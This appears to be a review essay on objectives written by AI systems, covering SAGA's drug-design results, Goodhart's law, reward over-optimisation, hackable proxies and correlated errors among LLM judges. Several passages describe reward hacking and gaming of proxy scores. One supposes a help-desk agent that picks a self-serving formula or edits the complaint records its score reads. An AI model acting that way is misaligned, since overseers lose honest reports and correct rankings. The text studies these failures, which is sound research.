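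That work aimed to find a new antibiotic against the bacterium *E. coli*. The search began with five objectives: predicted antibacterial activity, novelty, low predicted toxicity, absence of the structural patterns of known antibiotics, and similarity to compounds chemists could buy. A language model combined promising molecules into new ones, and the software multiplied the scores to get a single number.

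In the first round of one autopilot run, mean predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.105, but the analyser found that drug-likeness had fallen. Drug-likeness is a standard estimate of how much a molecule resembles existing drugs, based on properties such as size and solubility. More active molecules tended to be less drug-like (correlation −0.37). The analyser also reported that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines, chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly, and 40% contained morpholine rings, which are also unstable.

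The planner responded with two new objectives. One was a metabolic-stability score,

stability = max(0, 1 − sum of penalties),

with a penalty of 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each exposed phenol and 0.10 for each aldehyde or ketone. A molecule with one amine and one morpholine ring scores 0.73. The other took the standard drug-likeness estimate and reduced it for excessive complexity, for instance by a factor of 0.9 for every rotatable bond beyond six.

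This is the sort of thing a medicinal chemist would do, and Du and colleagues report that experts later confirmed that the stability score was correct. The experts can vouch for the list of fragile groups more easily than for the sizes of the penalties. Because the software multiplies scores, a molecule that scores 0.73 on stability needs 37% more predicted activity to tie with an otherwise identical one that scores 1. Nobody measured that trade-off, just as the help-desk agent didn't measure how many closed tickets make up for a complaint. The score also applies no penalty for a fragile group that isn't on the list.

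Du and colleagues tested whether changing the objectives helped by running the optimiser alone on the starting objectives, a version they called SAGA-Opt. It raised predicted activity but sacrificed drug-likeness, while all three modes of SAGA kept both at reasonable levels. Similarly, when designing permanent magnets without rare earths, SAGA-Opt raised magnetisation and supply-chain scores but found materials with poor thermodynamic stability. A reinforcement-learning agent designing a plant to separate butanol from water, with purity as its only objective, reached full separation but added equipment that did nothing, because the objective ignored the cost of equipment. SAGA added objectives for capital cost and the intensity of material flows, and purity stayed close to ideal.

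### How independent the computed gains are

Du and colleagues say that SAGA does not have access to the evaluation metrics while it runs, which is true of the metrics as a set, but much of their content enters the search in other ways. Four of the eleven metrics for antibiotics (activity, novelty, toxicity and known patterns) are essentially starting objectives of the search. The activity metric uses the same kind of predictor as the search, an ensemble of ten models trained on the same screening data. If that predictor overrates a family of molecules, the search will tend to find that family and the evaluation will score it highly. A fifth metric is the standard drug-likeness estimate, which forms the core of the objective that the planner added in autopilot mode. In a co-pilot run, a scientist judged some of the first candidates hard to make and asked for a synthetic-accessibility score,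 which is also one of the eleven metrics.

The overlap most affects the comparison with SAGA-Opt, which had no objective for drug-likeness and scored worse on it. The planner had received a background text with a request for "good drug likeness-related properties" and a warning against problematic substructures. So part of the result is that a search improves what someone sets it to improve. SAGA still turned a vague request into working code and raised drug-likeness without losing predicted activity. Its objectives also helped REINVENT4, a separate program for designing molecules, so their value doesn't depend on SAGA's own optimiser.

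The three modes performed about equally well on antibiotics, and the objectives that SAGA added in later rounds brought no obvious further gain. Du and colleagues attribute the similar performance to all the modes settling on a similar list of objectives. This suggests that most of the benefit came from adding a few standard checks early, which a chemist with a good checklist might also have done.

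In a separate test, the implementer coded five objectives that people had already coded, and its versions gave nearly the same scores as theirs on randomly chosen molecules. As with judge models, though, good performance on ordinary cases is weak evidence of good performance on the unusual ones that a search will turn up.

Other checks vary in how independent they are of the scores being optimised. For DNA sequences meant to switch genes on only in liver cells, the search maximised the output of a predictor built on a neural network called Enformer. Du and colleagues then tested the sequences on predictions of two other laboratory measurements. They describe these predictors as independent, but the predictions also came from Enformer, so the check may share some of the search's errors. The check on new materials is better because it used density functional theory, which calculates a material's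 properties from quantum mechanics. SAGA's scoring functions relied on pretrained models and empirical rules, so they are less likely to have the same errors as the check.

### Laboratory results

The laboratory tests are the strongest evidence that SAGA's objectives track something real, though this evidence is narrower than it may look. Whether a molecule stops bacteria growing does not depend on its score, so a molecule that scores well only because the activity predictor is wrong about it will fail in the laboratory, however many computed metrics it passes.

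Du and colleagues had 28 molecules synthesised and tested them on *E. coli*. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a helper compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to cross. Compound 4 was the most potent, working at 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three needed 128. Only compound 8 showed minimal toxicity to two lines of human cells at the dose where it worked. Its structural similarity to known antibiotics is 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly count anything below 0.4 as new. Du and colleagues call compound 8 a starting point and say that its potency and its ability to enter bacteria still need work.

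To choose the 28 compounds, the group took designs that passed the evaluation metrics, looked for similar compounds that two suppliers could provide, scored those compounds again and had experts choose among the ones that passed. For one supplier, all the designs came from co-pilot mode, in which scientists had already helped to set the objectives. The four active compounds therefore came from SAGA and chemists together, and they don't show what autopilot can do alone. Four in 28 is a respectable yield for a first screen, but the group didn't synthesise a matching set from SAGA-Opt, so nobody can say how many of the four a fixed objective would also have found.

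In the second laboratory test, SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours hide from the immune system. Of 24 candidates, three bound to it, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). Du and colleagues also checked whether the objective had ranked the binders above the others, using the Mann–Whitney test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce so uneven a ranking. SAGA's composite score separated binders from non-binders with p = 0.03, while none of the usual single metrics did so at the conventional threshold of p = 0.05.

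This is the paper's most direct evidence that an AI-written objective can be better than its ingredients, because the right answers came from a physical measurement. However, only 3 of the 24 candidates were binders, and p would have risen above 0.05 if those three had ranked just two or three places lower in total. People also supplied most of the ingredients. They gave SAGA a list of standard metrics and required it to keep eight of them, so it contributed the weights and the added terms. Ranking a new batch of nanobodies by the same composite score before anyone tested them would be a much stronger test.

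The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Can AI Scientists Discover Better Drugs?*, reports a stronger result from combining SAGA with DrugSAGE, a system that builds its own property predictors and optimisers. Against MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, the combination designed an antibiotic four times as potent as the human-designed lead compound. Its therapeutic index, roughly the ratio of the harmful dose to the effective one, was 32. The *E. coli* work had no such comparison with a human design. This work also delegates more to the AI, which builds the predictor that scores the molecules as well as choosing what to score. The abstract does not separate the effects of the predictor and the objectives, so a better predictor could account for much of the gain even if the objectives had never changed.

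## Goodhart's law and the search for high scores

SAGA's antibiotic search risked favouring molecules that its predictor overrated. This risk is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised that wording in 1997, but the law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England.

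In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes how the law came about. Around 1970 he estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank of England used it to argue that interest rates could control the money supply without direct limits on lending. After the limits ended in 1971, banks competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Similar equations failed in most developed countries at about the same time, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

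Goodhart joked in a footnote to a 1975 paper that a pattern economists have found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control, as quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. His equation had fitted the data well, and he thought it failed largely because the new policy changed how banks behaved.

### Four mechanisms

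In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the help-desk agent tries a thousand reply templates for an hour each, the one with the best score probably works well but probably also had an easy hour, so its score will tend to drop when the agent uses it again. Every inexact score has this problem, whether a person or an AI wrote it, though some formulas are noisier than others. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this isn't really Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, since noise alone makes the winner's score misleading without making the winner a bad choice.

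*Extremal* Goodhart occurs because very high scores may arise under conditions unlike those in which the relationship between score and goal was observed. Among staff who close 8 to 12 tickets an hour, the faster ones may well solve more problems, but closing 24 an hour may be possible only by sending stock replies. Sometimes the formula was a simplification that only ever held roughly, and sometimes the relationship itself changes past a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond its design limit. An AI author may make this worse if it knows help desks only from general descriptions, which mostly cover ordinary ones. But it can also easily invent extreme cases and check how its formula ranks them, which a busy manager is unlikely to do.

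An action can also break the causal connection that made a score informative, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *causal* Goodhart. Unsolved problems lead to complaints only if customers have a way to complain, so if the complaint link is removed, unsolved problems no longer affect the score. Typing a zero into the complaints log would set the score directly. A milder version occurs if the company trains all its staff in the product, which makes them both faster and better at solving problems. Customers benefit, but the remaining differences in speed become a weaker guide to who solves problems. Having an AI system write the formula matters more here than it does for noise, because the system can identify exactly which records the formula uses, and can change them if it also runs the help desk.

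*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a contractor paid per closed ticket might split each problem into three tickets. When a manager writes the score and an AI agent optimises it, the agent can be the other party. If the agent also writes the score, it doesn't need to outwit the author. But an agent with its own aims could choose a formula that served them, and the company would have no formula of its own to compare it with. This would be the largest change AI authorship could make, and also the most speculative.

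### The best of 1,000

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

proxy = goal + error,

where the goal and the error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Variances add, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. If a search draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy, the winner's expected score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. The goal and the error contribute equally to the proxy's variance, so each supplies half of that score on average, about 2.29.

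| Candidates | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected goal value | Expected goal value if the search could select on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Half of the winning score is error, but selection still helped a great deal. A random candidate has an expected goal value of 0, while the winner's value of 2.29 is higher than that of about 99% of candidates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's worth.

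When the variances differ, the goal's expected share of the score is

Var(goal) ÷ (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use to describe regressional Goodhart. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the share is one tenth. The best of 1,000 then scores about 10.3 and has a goal value of about 1.0, so the worse formula produces the more impressive number.

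The calculation also depends on the error being unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the goal's share becomes

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, worse candidates tend to get more flattering errors, as stock replies did at the help desk. The proxy's variance is still 2 and the best of 1,000 still scores 4.58, but the goal's share is now −0.25 and the winner's expected goal value is −1.15. The scores would look exactly the same in both cases, but someone who checked a random sample of candidates by hand could tell the cases apart, because here the score and the goal disagree even among ordinary candidates.

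### When errors have heavy tails

A random sample is less useful when problems occur only among the highest scores. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed what happens as a search keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of candidates, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise the pattern in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: as the tail of the score's error becomes heavier relative to the goal's, further selection first stops helping and then does harm.

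A good candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 9 to score above 10, while a bad candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 10.

| Distribution of errors | How many times likelier the good candidate is to score above 10 | The same for a score above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About 15,000 | Vastly more |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (chance of exceeding x proportional to x^−2.5) | 1.3 | 1.03 |

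With normal errors, a very high score is strong evidence of a good candidate. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, so further selection achieves nothing. With power-law errors, very high scores eventually stop being evidence of a good candidate. As selection gets stricter in this case, the expected goal value first rises, while the search is weeding out ordinary bad candidates, and then falls back towards the average of all candidates.

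El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a search can be before it risks becoming counterproductive, for a goal between 0 and 1 and a score with power-law errors. If the score and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-1,000 selection is stricter still, keeping the top 0.1%. These limits don't apply if the goal also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, in which case the score remains an excellent guide however strict the selection. In one of their calculations the error had the heavier tail, but the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

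The effect of selection depends on more than the error's tails, because the error may also depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance for every candidate, but have heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection increases, the expected goal value falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with poor candidates, and the goal value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

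In a deliberately simple simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommender system serves a user who grows to like whatever it shows, and the score underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider quite good. Yet the setting with the highest score, 61,099, reached only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting would have reached 56,539 on the goal.

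Capping the score does not remove the danger. A score such as the share of requirements met can't exceed 1. But the error is the score minus the goal, so the error has no upper limit if the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The simulated care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm had a good score and a very large error.

Maier and colleagues argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any dimension that the score leaves out. They add that no one can locate the breaking point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Their claim about prediction is more convincing than their claim about the default, because the theorems cover particular distributions and few people know what the errors of a real AI-written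 objective look like in the tail. Even if no one can calculate the breaking point beforehand, a separate measurement of the goal can reveal it during the search.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured such a breaking point in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimised answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

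They measured the extent of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n selection the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

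where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The group settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both made the gold score hold up better.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the goal always rises with the score. The gold model is a stand-in for people's preferences, so the experiment could not capture any difference between the two.

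More recent work has found similar declines with other measures of the goal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, rises and then falls as n grows. Wang and colleagues cite the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

Sometimes no initial improvement is visible. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while its correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger pool of 320 examples, the finished model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original, and its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

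According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, the true reward under best-of-n selection either moves in one direction as the number of candidates grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy, 1 again for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The winner's expected true reward is 0.49 with one candidate, 0.90 with 10, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem holds for best-of-n selection if the true reward, plotted against the proxy, itself changes direction at most once. That is often a reasonable assumption, and it makes the peak easier to find for anyone who hopes to stop there.

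How high the peak can be depends on how much information about the goal went into the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's set-up with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain in the goal is roughly

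σ√(2 × min(K, ln M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the goal among ordinary answers, K is the KL divergence that the search may use and M is the number of comparisons. (This version assumes that every comparison is relevant to every prompt.) Once K exceeds ln M, more search brings no further gain. More comparisons do, but very slowly: doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take 1,000⁴ of them, or a trillion. In the experiments, the square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, though ln M itself fitted nearly as well.

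The theorem is about comparisons, but its reasoning probably applies to formulas too. When an AI writes an objective from one sentence, the objective can contain only the information about the goal available from that sentence, its context and the AI's general knowledge, and searching longer doesn't add to that information.

Updating the proxy during the search can provide new information. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, with a fresh proxy for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score, so each extra round helps less than the one before. Wang and colleagues also report diminishing gains from repeated retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that had learned only from an expert AI model's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps on every iteration, even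 though each update had realigned it with the expert. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust.

### Large gaps and growing gaps

A large gap between the score and the goal does no harm by itself. Wahi gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. If the help-desk formula counted the problems solved and added 100, every score would be far too high, but the options would stay in the right order, so no amount of search would do damage. Wahi therefore suggests measuring how much the gap grows, by subtracting the gap at the start of the search from the gap later on. At the help desk, the gap between the score and the number of problems solved grew from 0 to 14 with the stock replies, and to 18 once the complaint link had gone.

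The gap between the score and the goal can grow without causing harm. In the best-of-n calculation with independent normal errors, going from 10 candidates to 10,000 widens the expected gap from 1.09 to 2.72, but the expected goal value rises by the same amount. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for the format of its answers about charts multiplied its reward by 4.7 but its accuracy by only 1.1. In another of the paper's experiments, the reward rose while an independent measure of quality fell. The gap grew in all three cases, so Wahi recommends reporting the score and the independent measure separately, in addition to the gap.

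The size of the gap also depends on the units of the score, which matters when an AI system may revise its own formula. If the help-desk agent doubles the weight on closed tickets on its first day, the score rises from 9 to 19 although nothing has changed for customers, and the gaps before and after the revision are not comparable. The number of problems solved can still be compared, and so can the number of hidden tests that a coding agent's program passes.

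## Reward misspecification when the author is an AI

The help-desk formula was wrong from the moment the agent wrote it. An hour of stock replies scores 20 and solves 6 problems, while an ordinary hour scores 9 and solves 9. The formula therefore ranks the worse hour higher, whether or not an hour of stock replies ever happens. *Reward misspecification* is a fault like this in the function itself. Wang and colleagues define it as a proxy's failure to rank the options in the same order as the true goal.

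Goodhart's law describes what happens when a search optimises a misspecified function. The function does little harm if the search never reaches the options the function ranks wrongly, so it can work for years and then fail when someone applies a stronger search. People can correct the function or limit the search.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

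J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes things worse. If the set contains no such pair, an improvement in the proxy can never do harm.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses the true order.

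That changes if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them rates all policies the same.

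The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Policies with equal expected reward therefore lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces of the two reward functions line up, there is a direction in which one reward rises while the other falls. The same directions exist among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't avoid the problem.

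For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. This applies to best-of-n selection from a fixed list, but the theorem doesn't help an author find the proxy. An author that chooses its own objective also usually writes that objective before the candidates exist.

The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit, because it counts reversals that no search would find. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue one. Optimising a hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with hand-built proxies in which it did so in five of nine settings.

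*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than that base policy. The help desk case counts as hacking because the help desk solved fewer problems after the search than before. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates with normal errors does not count, since the chosen candidate is still far better than a random one. This definition seems more useful for a company deciding whether to run a search, though it requires measuring the true goal before and after.

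### Objectives that leave something out

The help-desk formula doesn't include solved problems. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of fault by assuming that people value several attributes of the world and the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't go. They prove that if the search settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and raise the score by using the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

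They illustrate the model with a content recommender that affects ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. If it started with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 for each of the others, the total would fall from 18 to 14.1, although it might have reached 20 along the way.

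Their main theorem gives a condition, *compactness*, under which the damage has no limit. Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. If it holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives the true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Neth replies in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it holds both in cases where optimising a proxy does harm and in cases where it doesn't. Suppose that people value happiness x plus beauty y, that the possible states are those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and that the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x at about 4.25 and y at 0. For people who started at (3, 3), total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but for people who started at (2, 2), it rises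 from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even in a world where things can get only so bad.

Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* is the condition that, in any state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. If this holds, the proxy's optimum is not the best state. *Actual Balance* is the condition that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that any feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. If this holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

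The criticism is fair, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do state the proviso about floors in their theorem. Actual Balance has the opposite weakness. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, because optimisation drives omitted features to their floors and the condition is that this is worse than the present. But it does give people a practical way to test a particular formula, by asking whether they would accept the result if some omitted feature fell to its minimum, however high the score. For example, no company would accept a help desk that solved no problems. Both accounts describe the end point of a search with full control over the attributes, but real searches usually stop much earlier.

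*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a related result for an agent that divides limited effort among many qualities of its work. The agent puts too little effort into those the evaluator doesn't measure. Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because tools interact. If every tool adds one quality worth checking and every pair of tools adds another, ten tools create 55 such qualities and a hundred create 5,050. An evaluator that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

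This count gives trivial qualities the same weight as serious ones. The model also assumes that effort on one quality never improves another, but correctly diagnosing a customer's printer problem will improve several at once. Like Minimal Balance, the result compares the outcome with the ideal, not with doing nothing.

### From a faulty function to an unnoticed failure

None of these results depends on who wrote the function. The argument that self-chosen objectives carry extra risk adds two further premises:

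1. The function departs from the true goal somewhere.
2. The search can reach that place.
3. The author, the optimiser and the judge share errors, so the system's own review misses the departure.
4. Nothing independent of the system intervenes.

If all four conditions hold, the score can rise without anyone noticing that the true goal has not improved. This outcome isn't certain, because a search that can reach a bad option won't necessarily choose it.

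A score can depart from the goal even when the goal seems easy to measure, as when someone wants a faster program and a clock measures its running time. People nearly always want the speed subject to conditions, and in Ju's case the tests of those conditions failed. If a program can also check the conditions completely, the first premise is false and the argument doesn't apply. This is true of some tasks, especially in mathematics, but not of "make the help desk better".

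One objection to the second premise is that most searches are too weak to find the worst options, but this protection lasts only as long as the search stays weak. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. However, behaviour can change abruptly when the search improves. They cite a simulated running robot for which better optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A developer who had tested the reward with the older search would not have seen the problem.

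These two premises hold about as often for human-written functions as for AI-written ones, so any extra risk must come from shared errors and the lack of outside intervention.

### A second reviewer with correlated errors

The best-of-1,000 example shows how much shared errors matter. The winner's expected score was 4.58, of which 2.29 was real and 2.29 was error. Suppose that a second reviewer now scores the winner. The reviewer's error also has a standard normal distribution and is independent of the goal, but it has a correlation of r with the error in the first score. If the first error averages 2.29, the second averages 2.29r, so the reviewer's expected score is

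2.29 + 2.29r = 2.29(1 + r).

The expected difference between the two scores is 2.29(1 − r), which is the part of the overstatement that can be seen in the review. The scores also differ on ordinary candidates, typically by √(2(1 − r)), so the last column below divides the expected difference by this typical difference.

| Correlation r | Reviewer's expected score | Overstatement exposed | Relative to ordinary disagreement |
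|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.75 | 1.83 | 1.4 |
| 0.56 | 3.57 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.77 | 4.05 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.35 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 0 | – |

On average, a review with independent errors reveals the whole overstatement, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with those in the first score reveals only a tenth. That difference would look like routine disagreement, so the reviewer appears to confirm a score that is twice the candidate's true value. More reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help much. If each reviewer's errors have a correlation of r with those in the first score, the average of a hundred reviews still has an expected value of 2.29(1 + r).

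In this example the winner is still a good candidate, so the failed review leads only to false confidence. A failed review does more damage when scoring errors tend to favour worse candidates, because the search may then pick a worse-than-average candidate and the reviewer may approve it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

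Models can share wrong answers more often than random picking would produce because some wrong answers tempt everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared failure than chance would produce. They also measured how differently two models write by testing how much compressing their texts together helps. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a model that writes differently may therefore reduce shared failure, but it remained above chance even for the least similar pairs.

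The measurements closest to the table's r come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked judge models which of two answers was better. Among ten judgements of each pair, from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. By their formula,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation, the ten supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three of them were worth about 1.4.

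Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from errors in the reference answers, because when a reference answer is wrong, every accurate judge will appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation barely changed, but they used the weaker judges, which were already wrong much more often. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few wrong reference answers could account for a sizeable share of the apparent errors.

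*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers the best counter-evidence. LLM judges assessed whether a research report or a coding agent's record met a specific requirement. The researchers had removed ambiguous requirements, and two groups of people labelled every item and resolved their disagreements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, and each model had its own pattern of errors. On coding, for example, GPT-5.4 was too strict and the other two were too lenient.

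These overlaps are less reassuring than they look, because judges that err this rarely would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding if their errors were independent. If overlap means the share of all errors made by either judge that both made, the reported overlaps correspond to correlations of a little over 0.2. That is much lower than 0.56 and about the same as among the open-weight judges.

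Shared errors are more common on some other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of rubric judge.

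The evidence suggests that models' errors are partly shared. If the correlation between errors is 0.2, checking with a second model would reveal most of the overstatement, but at 0.56 it would reveal less than half. These estimates are rough because the correlations are for right-or-wrong verdicts, while the table assumes continuous errors. If each verdict comes from applying a cut-off to a continuous score, the underlying errors are usually more correlated than the verdicts.

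The choice of reviewer can make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges. The small judges make more mistakes, but mostly different ones. A weaker model may therefore provide more independent evidence than a second frontier model from another company, though the three frontier judges were still more accurate by majority vote (93.3%) than a panel that mixed both kinds (91.5%).

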